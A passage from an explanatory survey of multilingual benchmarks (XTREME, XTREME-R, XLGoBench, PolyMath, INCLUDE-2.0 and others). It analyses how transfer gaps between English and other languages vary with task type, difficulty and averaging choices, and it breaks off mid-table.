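Hu's group chose tasks on which models still performed worse than humans when transferring to other languages. The tasks also had to test transfer at different levels, from single words to whole sentences. Training had to take less than a day on one GPU, and the licence had to let anyone use and redistribute the data.

| Task | What the model does | Languages | Same test items in every language? |
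|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | Judges inferences | 15 | Yes |
| PAWS-X | Recognises paraphrases | 7 | Yes |
| Universal Dependencies | Tags parts of speech | 33 | No |
| WikiANN | Finds names | 40 | No |
| XQuAD | Marks answers in a paragraph | 11 | Yes |
| MLQA | Marks answers in a paragraph | 7 | Partly |
| TyDiQA-GoldP | Marks answers in a paragraph | 9 | No |
| BUCC | Picks out translated pairs from two collections | 5 | No |
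| Tatoeba | Finds a sentence's translation | 33 | No |

MLDoc didn't fit these criteria. Hu and colleagues note that it "can be solved by matching keywords". The Reuters licence, which had stopped Schwenk and Li from distributing the stories, would also have been an obstacle.

XTREME draws its languages from the 100 with the largest Wikipedias, since an encoder needs raw text to learn from. Nineteen of these appeared in at least three of the datasets, but most were Indo-European or major world languages, so XTREME added 21 from less represented families that appeared in at least one dataset. Coverage is still uneven. German is in eight of the nine tasks, while Burmese is only in named entity recognition, so a model could fail completely in Burmese without much effect on its average.

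### Names labelled from Wikipedia links

The CoNLL data cover four languages, far too few for a suite of 40. WikiANN covers 176 because a program, rather than people, labelled it using the links in Wikipedia articles. If an Indonesian article links the word "Surabaya" to the page about that city, and a knowledge base lists the page's subject as a city, the program labels the word as a location. It then uses the links between language versions of a page to copy the type from one language to another. WikiANN has only three types: persons, locations and organisations.

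Automatic labels make scores harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues couldn't estimate human performance because no person had labelled the data. The Thai data also look faulty. All four encoders they tested had an F1 below 4 in Thai, including XLM-R, which scored 77.4% on natural language inference in Thai. If XLM-R's F1 had been 60 instead of 1.3, its average over the 40 languages would have been 1.5 points higher.

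### Transfer gaps by task

The table shows transfer gaps calculated from Hu and colleagues' scores for each language, using F1 for named-entity recognition and question answering. The last column shows the difference between XLM-R's English score and an estimate of human performance. Using target-language scores there would be circular, because the difference would already include the transfer gap.

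| | mBERT's transfer gap | XLM-R's transfer gap | XLM-R's distance from people in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 24.7 | 23.0 | 0.9 |
| WikiANN | 23.6 | 19.8 | No estimate |
| MLQA | 21.9 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| XQuAD | 20.9 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| TyDiQA | 17.6 | 7.2 | 18.6 |
| XNLI | 16.5 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| PAWS-X | 14.1 | 9.7 | 2.8 |

XLM-R's transfer gap is more closely related to the kind of task than to the task's difficulty in English. The two tasks that label individual words have the largest gaps for both models. XLM-R's gap is largest on part-of-speech tagging, where its English score is within a point of human performance, and smallest on TyDiQA, where its English score is furthest from human performance.

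The paper's own table of gaps makes question answering look worse, because it uses exact match. XLM-R's gap on XQuAD is then 16.3 points instead of 10.9. The same table gives XLM-R a gap of 12.4 on PAWS-X, but this doesn't agree with the scores by language, which give 9.7. (In Chinese alone, the gap is 12.4.)

Only XNLI, PAWS-X and XQuAD have fully parallel test sets, and XLM-R's overall gaps on these three are within 1.2 points of each other. The test sets cover different languages, but all three include German, Spanish and Chinese. In German and Spanish, XLM-R's gap averages 5.6 points on XNLI, 4.8 on PAWS-X and 5.3 on XQuAD. In Chinese, the gaps are 10.5, 12.4 and 27.2, so the gap is much larger for question answering than for the other two tasks in Chinese, but not in German and Spanish.

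On the other tasks, the transfer gap partly reflects how hard each language's test is. MLQA's questions are translations, but the passages come from each language's own Wikipedia. In TyDiQA, people wrote the questions separately in each language, without seeing the answers. XLM-R scored 77.4 in Indonesian and 71.5 in English. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Indonesian passages may be simpler, which would make TyDiQA's small gap misleading.

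Comparing zero-shot transfer with training in the target language avoids this problem, because both models take the same tests. The XTREME paper does this with mBERT on the three tasks that had labelled training data in the target languages. These are the average F1 scores:

| | Zero-shot | 1,000 target-language examples | All target-language training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 71.5 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
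| WikiANN | 62.2 | 77.9 | 88.3 |
| TyDiQA | 59.7 | 58.7 | 74.5 |

TyDiQA is the hardest of the three tasks even with all the labels, but zero-shot transfer loses only 14.8 points on it, compared with 18.3 on part-of-speech tagging and 26.1 on named-entity recognition. This comparison also doesn't support the idea that harder tasks transfer worse. Training on a thousand labelled examples recovers most of the loss on part-of-speech tagging but none of it on question answering, where the zero-shot model had trained on more examples than that in English.

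Word order may explain why tagging transfers badly. In Spanish, "una casa blanca" ("a white house") has the order article, noun, adjective, which is rare in English. Hu and colleagues measured how accurately mBERT tagged three-word sequences. Its average accuracy in the other languages was 50.6% when the tag sequence occurred in the English training data and 12.1% when it didn't. In English, the drop was smaller, from 90.3% to 63.0%.

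A task with a large transfer gap can also have a small gap between methods. XLM-R's average was 13.8 points above mBERT's on XNLI and 12.1 on XQuAD, but only 3.2 on WikiANN and 2.3 on part-of-speech tagging, the two tasks with the largest transfer gaps.

### What changed in XTREME-R

By April 2021, the best XTREME average had risen from XLM-R's 68.2 to 81.4. Ruder, Constant and colleagues (2021), in *XTREME-R*, found that much of the progress was in retrieval, the category that contains BUCC and Tatoeba, where mBERT had scored 47.7 and the best new system scored 92.7. Training on translated sentence pairs greatly improved retrieval, because finding translations is similar to the training task, but it did little for the other tasks.

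The leaderboard kept by Google Research shows how much two tasks can move an average of nine. Baidu's ERNIE-M, from January 2021, scored 80.9, which is 12.7 points above XLM-R. Its retrieval score was 91.9, against XLM-R's 61.6, so retrieval contributed

$$\frac{2}{9}\,(91.9-61.6)\approx 6.7 \text{ points},$$

or more than half of the lead.

Ruder and colleagues dropped BUCC and PAWS-X, which had less room left for improvement and covered few languages. They added three harder tasks:

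- XCOPA gives a sentence and two alternatives, and the model picks the more plausible cause or effect. The best systems scored about 95% on the English original but only about 70% on XCOPA, where guessing gives 50%.
- LAReQA asks a model to find the sentences that answer a question. Each question has 11 correct answers, one per language, among about 13,000 candidates.
- Mewsli-X takes a name from a news story and asks for the matching description among a million, written in 50 languages.

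The last two are harder than Tatoeba because the candidates are in many languages at once. An encoder that groups sentences by language can still find the right English sentence when all the candidates are in English, but when the languages are mixed, it may rank wrong answers in the question's language above right answers in other languages.

XTREME-R also has ten more languages than XTREME, including Wolof, Haitian Creole and Cusco Quechua. Because zero-shot scores varied so much, Ruder and colleagues recommended choosing models on development data from a single target language, rather than on English development data as XTREME had recommended.

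### How an average can reverse a ranking

Replacing PAWS-X with XCOPA can change which model comes first. The scores below are from *mmBERT*, which compares its larger encoder with the smaller XLM-R.

| | XLM-R | mmBERT | mmBERT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 85.9 | 87.7 | 1.8 |
| XCOPA | 61.2 | 67.5 | 6.3 |
| WikiANN | 61.4 | 58.2 | −3.2 |
| Parts of speech | 74.3 | 74.0 | −0.3 |

Suppose a suite consisted of PAWS-X, WikiANN and parts of speech. XLM-R would win, with an average of 73.9 against 73.3. If XCOPA replaced PAWS-X, mmBERT would win by 66.6 to 65.6. The lead in an average is the average of the leads:

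$$\frac{1.8-3.2-0.3}{3}\approx -0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{6.3-3.2-0.3}{3}\approx 0.9 .$$

Every task has the same official weight, but tasks on which models' scores are far apart have more influence on the ranking. PAWS-X has little influence here because the two models are so close on it. A very hard task can have the same problem: mBERT scored 56.1 on XCOPA, not far above guessing, so XCOPA would hardly separate it from an even weaker model. (On all eight tasks in the paper, mmBERT leads by 72.8 to 70.4.)

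The choice of languages can also reverse a ranking. The small encoder in *ModernELECTRA* averages 67.8 on the 26 XTREME languages in its pretraining data, slightly ahead of Multilingual MiniLM's 67.3. Across all XTREME languages, it averages 62.7, behind MiniLM's 66.4.

Grouping tasks into categories also changes their weights. The published XTREME averages weight all nine tasks equally, while those in XTREME-R weight four categories equally. In XTREME-R, mT5-XXL, a model with 13 billion parameters, beats XLM-R on six of the seven tasks outside retrieval, but its overall score is lower, 64.6 against 65.3, because it does so badly on retrieval. This is partly because Ruder and colleagues lacked the resources to fine-tune such a large model for LAReQA and Mewsli-X in the way they did the other models, so its scores on those two tasks aren't directly comparable.

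### Diagnostic tests

An average can't show what kind of mistake a model makes, so Ruder and colleagues added MultiCheckList, a set of simple question-answering tests in 50 languages. Translators translated templates, and a program filled in names and adjectives. One English item is "Ben is smaller than Frank. Who is less small?" The table shows XLM-R's error rates on four of the six tests after training on English question answering.

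| | Errors in English | Average errors in 50 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a job from a nationality | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| Comparing two people | 7.0% | 47.3% |
| Matching properties to objects | 38.5% | 64.8% |
| Words such as "very" | 90.4% | 90.9% |

The test on words such as "very" is the hardest and has almost no transfer gap, but only because XLM-R also fails it in English. The comparison test shows transfer more clearly, because XLM-R makes few errors on it in English, French or Italian but gets every item wrong in Turkish, Basque and Swahili.

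Many of the results are exactly 0% or 100%. Each test uses few templates, so one awkward translation can probably spoil a whole test in that language. The results are more useful for finding problems to investigate than for measuring how well XLM-R handles Turkish.

XTREME-R's other tool, ExplainaBoard, sorts test items by features such as answer length. On XQuAD, ERNIE-M did best on short answers in almost every language checked, and in Greek its scores on short and long answers differed by more than 40 points. ERNIE-M beat XLM-R by a wide margin overall, but XLM-R did better on longer answers in English.

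### The suites in 2026

In October 2025, the newest entry on the XTREME leaderboard was still Alibaba's VECO 2.0, from March 2023. The XTREME code last changed in January 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software.

VECO 2.0 averages 85.8 on the leaderboard and people average 93.3, but the two figures aren't comparable because the human average covers only three categories. It leaves out retrieval, which has no human estimate. Over the same three categories, VECO 2.0 averages 84.2, so it trails people by 9.1 points instead of 7.5. Missing results distort the ranking even more. mT5 has a higher question-answering score than any other entry from before October 2021, yet its overall score is 40.9 because the average counts the two categories where it has no results as zeros.

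Papers on new encoders still use XTREME's tasks, but each chooses its own subset. *mmBERT* and Tamayo and colleagues replace XTREME's retrieval tasks with MTEB, a large benchmark for text embeddings. *BidirLM* (Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues, 2026) leaves out question answering and adds tasks on code and mathematics.

XTREME averages from different papers therefore can't be compared. The smaller XLM-R averages 70.4 in *mmBERT* but 75.4 in the tests by Tamayo and colleagues, who omit XCOPA and count only languages in their own model's training data. mmBERT's lead over XLM-R is far more stable, at 2.4 points in one paper and 2.3 in the other. Without an active leaderboard, researchers have to rerun the older encoders themselves, as *ModernELECTRA* does with three of them.

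Suites are also common among newer multilingual benchmarks. In the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 22 of the 51 benchmarks were mixed or combined existing datasets. Reusing old datasets is riskier with large language models, whose training data may include the answers. The audit cites evidence that GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro were probably trained on PAWS-X.

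## Puzzles whose difficulty can be set

The tasks in a suite such as XTREME differ in text, languages and scoring as well as difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Puzzles generated by a program come closer, because the program can make the same puzzle longer or shorter and produce each version in any language for which somebody has translated a few template sentences. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) used such puzzles to measure how the gap between English and other languages changes with difficulty. The gap was close to zero on easy puzzles and on very hard ones, and largest in between.

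### Five puzzles in seven languages

XLGoBench, released in May 2026, has five kinds of puzzle:

| Puzzle | What the model does | What makes it harder | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Works out a merchant's wealth after each deal | More deals | 100 to 600 |
| Rooms | Follows a list of keys from room to room and names the last room | More rooms and keys | 32 to 2,090 |
| Rooms with chance | Names the eight most likely final rooms when each key can lead to two rooms | More rooms | 9 to 61 |
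| Friends | Finds the shortest chain of friends between two people | More friendships | 70 to 720 |
| Tournament | Ranks players from the results of their matches | More matches | 100 to 400 |

The languages are English, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Tamil and Telugu. Jain and colleagues tested three Google models (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B) and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai. For each puzzle they chose 20 levels of difficulty, from one that Gemini 3 Flash nearly always solved to one that it almost never solved. They used 50 questions per level in each language, for a total of about 140,000 prompts. Because Flash-Lite is weaker, they gave it easier versions of three of the puzzles.

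In one merchant puzzle, a merchant leaves somebody called R4257 with a capital of 7. The wind has scattered the pages of his account book, so his deals are out of order. Here are four of the eight:

- From N4611 he went to O5557, who multiplied his money by −4 and took a fee of 2.
- From W9928 he went to N4611, who multiplied it by −1 and took a fee of 1.
- From O5557 he went to Z1106, who multiplied it by 2 and took a fee of 6.
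- From R4257 he went to W9928, who multiplied it by 1 and took a fee of 6.

The solution begins with the last entry, because it starts from R4257. This entry leaves the merchant with 7 × 1 − 6 = 1. The entry that starts from W9928 comes next and gives 1 × (−1) − 1 = −2. The deal with O5557 then gives −2 × (−4) − 2 = 6, and the deal with Z1106 gives 6 × 2 − 6 = 6. The other four deals work the same way, and the full answer is 1, −2, 6, 6, −3, 7, 7, −9.

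A merchant with wealth $w_t$ has $w_{t+1} = a_t w_t + b_t$ after the next deal. All these numbers lie between −9 and 9, so no single step is hard. A puzzle with 300 deals is hard because the model has to find 300 entries in the right order and calculate each one correctly, and one mistake usually makes every later result wrong.

### The fitted curve and the largest gap

To compare languages, Jain and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the accuracy of each model in each language. The formula comes from earlier work by Raju and Netrapalli on how errors build up in language models:

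$$f_\ell(c)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{k/(r_\ell c^2)} t^{k-1}e^{-t}\,dt,\qquad k=\frac{q_\ell}{2}.$$

Here $f_\ell(c)$ is the accuracy in language $\ell$ on puzzles of complexity $c$, which could be the number of deals. As $c$ grows, the upper limit of the integral falls, and accuracy falls with it. Dividing by $\Gamma(k)$, the same integral taken to infinity, keeps the result between 0 and 1. The number $r_\ell$ reflects how often the model makes a basic error and sets how soon accuracy falls. The number $q_\ell$ is related to how many plausible wrong choices the model has at each step and sets the shape of the fall.

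The formula is easier to follow when $q_\ell=2$, because it then reduces to

$$f_\ell(c)=1-e^{-1/(r_\ell c^2)}.$$

Suppose that $1/\sqrt{r_\ell}$ is 200 in English and 160 in another language, where errors are more common. These invented values give the following accuracies:

| Complexity | 50 | 100 | 180 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0 | 98.2 | 70.9 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| Other language | 100.0 | 92.3 | 54.6 | 14.8 | 2.5 |
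| Gap | 0.0 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 7.3 | 1.4 |

The model is equally prone to error in the other language at every level of difficulty, yet the gap rises from zero to 16 points and then almost disappears. A test with only one level of difficulty could show any of these gaps.

Jain and colleagues summarise each pair of curves by their largest gap, which they call the signed max divergence:

$$\text{SMD}(\ell)=f_{\text{English}}(c^*)-f_\ell(c^*),\qquad c^*=\arg\max_c\,\lvert f_{\text{English}}(c)-f_\ell(c)\rvert .$$

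They find the complexity $c^*$ at which the two curves are furthest apart, and subtract the other language's accuracy there from the English accuracy. A positive value means that English is ahead. In the invented example, the difference is 16.3 points. The measure is rarely zero even if a model is equally good in both languages, because it is taken where the chance difference between the curves is largest.

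The rise and fall of the gap between languages is partly built into the design. If a model solves every puzzle at one end of the range and none at the other, whatever the language, there can't be a gap at either end. But Jain and colleagues couldn't know in advance that accuracy on the easiest puzzles would be close to 100% in every language, or that it would usually fall sooner in other languages than in English.

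### Gaps by model and language

The tournament puzzle has the most consistent gaps. The table shows the largest gap in points, with its standard deviation.

| | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese | Tamil | Telugu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.9 ± 6.4 | 27.5 ± 6.4 | 19.4 ± 6.2 | 24.8 ± 6.3 | 35.3 ± 6.3 | 25.0 ± 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.5 ± 3.5 | 24.4 ± 3.8 | 25.1 ± 3.8 | 16.5 ± 3.8 | 20.7 ± 4.3 | 16.5 ± 4.7 |
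| Gemma 4 31B | 14.1 ± 5.2 | 9.8 ± 5.3 | −4.6 ± 7.8 | 13.9 ± 6.6 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 6.3 ± 5.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2.7 ± 4.2 | 4.1 ± 5.6 | 14.7 ± 3.8 | 8.8 ± 3.3 | 4.3 ± 4.3 | 1.9 ± 4.5 |

A gap counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 times its standard deviation. Across all five puzzles, 59 of the 120 gaps are significant, and English is ahead in 58 of those. Chance alone would produce about six significant gaps if these were ordinary differences, but it may produce more here because the measure selects the largest gap on the curve.

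The next table averages the gaps over the six languages.

| | Merchant | Rooms | Rooms with chance | Friends | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2 | 41.2 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.3 | 15.8 | 7.6 | −6.0 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.4 | 10.1 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10.8 | 20.1 | 9.0 | −10.4 | 6.1 |

The gap, averaged over models and puzzles, is largest in Telugu (14.9 points) and Tamil (14.1), followed by Hindi (13.0), Arabic (12.5), Japanese (8.5) and Chinese (5.8). Jain and colleagues suggest that Telugu and Tamil have the least training data of the six.

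The widest gap is 61.2 ± 6.5 points, between English and Arabic for Flash-Lite on the merchant puzzle. With about 122 deals, Flash-Lite solved 88% of the English puzzles and 27% of the Arabic ones. GLM-5.1 had the only significant gap in the other direction, scoring 25.5 ± 5.3 points higher in Chinese than in English on the friends puzzle. Its developer, Z.ai, emphasizes Chinese in training.

Gemini 3 Flash has very large gaps on the rooms puzzle and none on the version with chance, although the two have a similar set-up. The reason may be length, since the harder rooms puzzles have hundreds of rooms, while the version with chance never has more than 61 and so gives the model much less Hindi or Telugu text to search.

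The gap between two models can also grow and then shrink as puzzles get harder. On the fitted curves for the English merchant puzzle, GLM-5.1 solves about 35% of puzzles with 207 deals, while Gemini 3 Flash solves 80% with 251. Gemini 3 Flash's lead at around 207 deals is therefore at least 45 points, but both models fail almost all of the hardest puzzles.

The better model can also depend on the language. Over the whole range of the tournament puzzle, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 42.7% in English and GLM-5.1 averaged 40.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Telugu, GLM-5.1 was clearly ahead, 38.7% to 34.5%.

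### Translation, tokens and thinking time

A prompt in XLGoBench is built from only about five templates, so checking the translations takes little work. Native speakers compared each translation with the English, and a second group audited the results. They left 70% unchanged and made small stylistic changes to the rest.

Jain and colleagues give two further reasons to think that translation errors didn't cause the gaps. First, models solved nearly all the easiest puzzles in every language, which they couldn't have done if a template were wrong. Second, for each puzzle on which Gemini 3 Flash or Flash-Lite had a significant gap, the researchers translated the template back into English from the language with the largest gap. The back-translations shared at least 95% of their words with the original English, and accuracy on them didn't differ significantly from accuracy on the original prompts.

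These checks make a serious mistranslation very unlikely, but an awkward phrase could still matter. If it caused a misreading once in every 1,000 deals, it would spoil only about 1% of the puzzles with 10 deals but 18% of those with 200:

$$1-0.999^{10}\approx 0.01,\qquad 1-0.999^{200}\approx 0.18 .$$

Translating back into English may also remove the awkwardness that caused the trouble.

Tokenization is another possible cause. The same puzzle can take many more word pieces, or tokens, in Tamil than in English, and a longer input could cause more errors even if the model knew both languages equally well. In preliminary checks, Jain and colleagues found that models whose token counts vary widely between languages, such as GLM-5.1, don't necessarily have larger gaps. But the models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence, and Jain and colleagues leave the question open.

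They found no clear link between the gaps and the length of a model's reasoning before it answers. Only 2 of the 20 correlations (one per model and puzzle) were significant, and in both, GLM-5.1 had smaller gaps in the languages where its reasoning was longer. But with six languages, a correlation has to be almost perfect to be significant, and 14 of the 20 had the same sign, so a moderate link is still possible. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents, most of the gap between languages remained for Claude Opus 4.7 even at the highest reasoning settings.

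### The Multilingual Reasoning Gym

*Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) covers many more tasks but only three levels of difficulty. The benchmark, which Apple released in March 2026, extends an English program that generates problems in algebra, logic, games and other subjects. It has 94 tasks in 14 languages. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the templates, and native speakers checked samples in ten of the languages, but not in Bengali, Telugu or Swahili.

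Dobler and colleagues generated 50 problems per task and gave each model eight attempts at each. The easiest setting uses the original program's default values. The other two settings are a quarter and three quarters of the way through each task's range of difficulty. The table compares accuracy in English with average accuracy in the other 13 languages.

| | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
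| Qwen3-14B, English | 68.1 | 54.2 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, other languages | 63.8 | 47.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, gap | 4.3 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, English | 61.2 | 49.2 | 35.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, other languages | 53.7 | 42.6 | 30.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, gap | 7.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |

The gap for Qwen3-14B rises and then falls, as in XLGoBench, while the gap for gpt-oss-20b only falls. That could be the falling part of the same curve, since gpt-oss-20b gets only 61% in English on the easiest setting. But an average over 94 tasks is a poor test of the pattern, because each task has its own curve. At any one setting, a model may solve nearly all of the problems in one task and none in another, and neither task would add much to the gap.

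The result also depends on whether the gap is measured in points or as a share of the English score. For gpt-oss-20b, the gap shrinks by a third in points but grows slightly as a share, from 12% to 14%. For Qwen3-14B, the gap is largest at the middle setting by both measures.

The gap between the two models shrinks as the problems get harder. Qwen3-14B leads gpt-oss-20b in English by 6.9 points on the easiest setting, 5.0 on the middle one and 0.7 on the hardest. In the other languages its average lead falls from 10.1 points to 5.1 and then 2.3. Its lead over the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B also shrinks, from 26.7 points to 21.3 and then 15.8 over all 14 languages.

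Some of the gap between languages has little to do with reasoning. Dobler and colleagues found that Qwen3 models sometimes reached the right answer to a German question but gave it in English, as "green" instead of "grün", and the scoring program counted it as wrong. Six of the tasks also use English words or sentences in every language version. In one, the model is told in Spanish to spell the English word "palpation" backwards.

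### PolyMath

PolyMath changes the difficulty by using different problems. For this benchmark, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 500 mathematics problems, 125 at each of four levels, and produced them in 18 languages:

- **Low:** school word problems, taken from MGSM.
- **Medium:** university exercises, entrance exams and easier competitions.
- **High:** harder competitions, such as the American AIME.
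- **Top:** olympiad problems, with 25 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

GPT-4o drafted the translations for the difficulty levels above low, and language experts corrected them. The experts found content errors in up to 20% of the drafts in some languages.

The overall score gives each level twice the weight of the one below it. If $a_1$ to $a_4$ are the accuracies from low to top, the score is

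$$\frac{a_1+2a_2+4a_3+8a_4}{15}.$$

A 15-point gap between languages at the low level therefore lowers the score by 1 point, while the same gap at the top level lowers it by 8. The two best models of spring 2025, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.6 and 52.2, with about 40% accuracy at the top level. Models have since become much better at mathematics.

In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested the small model Qwen3-4B on the first three levels in English and nine other languages. They also ran it with an English version of the question inserted at the start of its reasoning. The last row, from the PolyMath paper, shows how much of each problem is ordinary language rather than formulas.

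| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5 | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| Average of nine other languages | 79.4 | 66.3 | 46.1 |
| Gap | 17.1 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| Gap with the English question inserted | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Ordinary language in the problem | 97% | 44% | 56% |

The gap between English and the other languages is widest on the easiest problems, unlike in XLGoBench. Swahili has a large effect, since Qwen3-4B scores 67 points lower in Swahili than in English at the low level and 25 points lower at the high level. Without Swahili, the gap still shrinks as difficulty rises, from 10.8 points to 5.9 and then 5.7.

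A problem that is easy in English can be hard in Swahili if the model misreads the question. Kang and colleagues conclude that misreading causes most of the gap between languages, because inserting the English question removes most of the gap at every difficulty level. In Swahili, inserting it raised accuracy at the low level from 29% to 88%. The English question would also make up for a bad Swahili translation. MGSM does have translation errors, but probably not nearly enough to explain a gain of 59 points.

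Formulas may explain why the gap is smaller at the higher levels. They look the same in every language, so a model that misses some of the words can often still understand the problem. The medium problems contain the least ordinary language. When working in other languages, Qwen3-4B keeps 89% of its best accuracy on them, compared with 82% at the low level and 85% at the high level. For gpt-oss-20b, the share is 97%, compared with 91% and 92%. The amount of ordinary language in the problems predicts these shares better than their difficulty does.

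PolyMath therefore changes both the mathematics and the amount of language. XLGoBench doesn't fully separate the two either, since every extra deal in the merchant puzzle adds another sentence. Researchers could separate them by making the arithmetic harder without adding text, or by adding irrelevant sentences without changing the calculation.

The difficulty levels probably carry over between languages. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) found in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* that predictors trained on a model's internal activations in one language could also rank competition problems by difficulty in 20 others, with only slightly lower accuracy.

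### What puzzles leave out

XLGoBench uses a tiny part of each language. A merchant puzzle with 300 deals repeats almost the same sentence 300 times, with codes such as R4257 instead of names. The answer-format instructions are in English in every version, and the answer is little more than a list of numbers or codes. A model could do well on the Tamil version without being able to write a letter or understand a joke in Tamil.

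Jain and colleagues therefore treat a gap on their puzzles as enough to show that a model is weaker in a language, but don't treat the absence of a gap as evidence that it is equally good. Even a gap needs some care to interpret, because few people ask a chatbot to follow hundreds of shuffled transactions, and a model that is 61 points worse in Arabic at 122 transactions may be equally good in both languages at ten.

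Test items from XNLI and PAWS-X may be in a model's training data, but a model is unlikely to have seen the answers to these puzzles because the program generates new ones at random. Long puzzles are expensive to run, though. Jain and colleagues estimate testing cost about $2,100 for Gemini 3 Flash and $6,900 for GLM-5.1, and they expect larger models to cost more. They suggest using fewer questions at the two ends of the difficulty range, where there is hardly any gap to measure.

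## Tests of knowledge and of multi-step work in 2025 and 2026

A model can solve a merchant puzzle in Tamil without knowing anything about the places where people speak Tamil. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measure that local knowledge or the ability to complete tasks with many steps. Researchers now use them as they used XNLI around 2020, to compare models on difficult tasks in many languages. As with other tests of prompted models, a gap between languages may have little to do with transfer.

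### The same exam question in two languages

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from exams in 91 languages and 86 countries. The exams range from school physics to driving licences, and the questions come from local sources, not from translations of English tests. GPT-5.5 then translated every question into English and sorted the questions into four types:

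- **General:** the answer is the same everywhere, as in mathematics.
- **Local rules:** the answer depends on the country, like a speed limit or a voting age.
- **Well-documented local facts:** English reference works cover them, like a capital city or a major war.
- **Little-documented local facts:** mostly local sources cover them, like a traditional instrument or a regional dish.

Two people sorted a sample of 100 questions using the same definitions. They agreed with each other on 76, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them 79.5% of the time on average, so the types are somewhat hard to tell apart.

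Each model answers every question twice, once in the original language and once in English. If it is right only in English, it probably has the knowledge but struggles with the original language. If it is wrong both times, it may lack the knowledge. The table shows results in per cent for some of the models, with the three regional types combined.

| | Right in original | Right in English | Right only in original | Right only in English |
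|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9 | 69.2 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8 | 69.6 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.9 | 61.1 | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 53.6 | 56.6 | 12.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9 | 43.9 | 13.0 | 24.0 |

Across all 24 models, the share of regional questions that a model gets right only in English runs from 3.8% to 24.0%. Romanou and colleagues mostly use a different figure, $D$, which is the share of questions answered correctly in English that the model gets wrong in the original language. On regional questions, $D$ runs from 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 57.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

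A model that reads Swahili badly should have trouble with Swahili mathematics as well as Kenyan history, so the general questions serve as a control:

$$\Delta = D_{\text{regional}} - D_{\text{general}} .$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, $\Delta$ is 57.5 − 54.2 = 3.3 points. Across all 24 models, the largest $\Delta$ is 5.8 points, and seven models have a negative value. Most of these errors therefore seem to come from general difficulty with the language rather than from local facts that a model can recall only in English.

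English is an imperfect baseline here, though. All four commercial models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on regional questions in the original language than in English, while 18 of the 20 open models scored higher in English. A strong model may recall a local fact more easily in the language it learned it in. But Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored 5.6 points lower in English on general questions, which need no local knowledge, so GPT-5.5's translations probably contain errors. Some questions about spelling or grammar may also stop making sense when translated into English, and language and linguistics is the largest subject, with 28,000 questions.

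The benefit of asking questions in their original language also varies between places that share a language. Averaged over the models, asking in Chinese instead of English raised scores by 3.6 points on regional questions from mainland China but lowered them by 1.2 points on those from Hong Kong.

### Little-known facts and bigger models

The four types of question allow a test of whether harder questions widen the gap between models. These are accuracies in the original languages:

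| | Well-documented local facts | General | Local rules | Little-documented local facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 75.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 70.9 | 66.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.4 | 37.5 | 36.9 | 29.5 |
| Gemini's lead over Gemma | 6.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 |
| Gemini's lead over Llama | 48.0 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 45.7 |

The question types rank in the same order of difficulty for all three models. Gemini's lead over Gemma grows with each step up in difficulty, consistent with the common claim, but its lead over Llama is widest on the easiest type. Guessing scores 25%, so Llama's score has little room to fall on the hardest questions.

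Romanou and colleagues also asked whether bigger open models have a smaller gap between English and the original language. They used only general questions and fitted an equation of the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log P + \beta_2 c + \beta_3\, c \log P,$$

with further terms for the question, the language and the model family. Here $p$ is the probability of a right answer, $P$ is the number of parameters, and $c$ is 1 in the original language and 0 in English. The estimate for $\beta_1$ is 0.430, so bigger models do better. The estimate for $\beta_2$ is −0.371, so a model of average size does worse in the original language. A positive $\beta_3$ would mean that this disadvantage shrinks with size. Its estimate is 0.079, but values from −0.214 to 0.447 are also plausible, so Romanou and colleagues find no reliable evidence that the gap narrows.

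Given their accuracy figures, the gaps could narrow more than this suggests. The table shows how many points higher each model scored in English on the general questions.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 16.3 | 10.1 |
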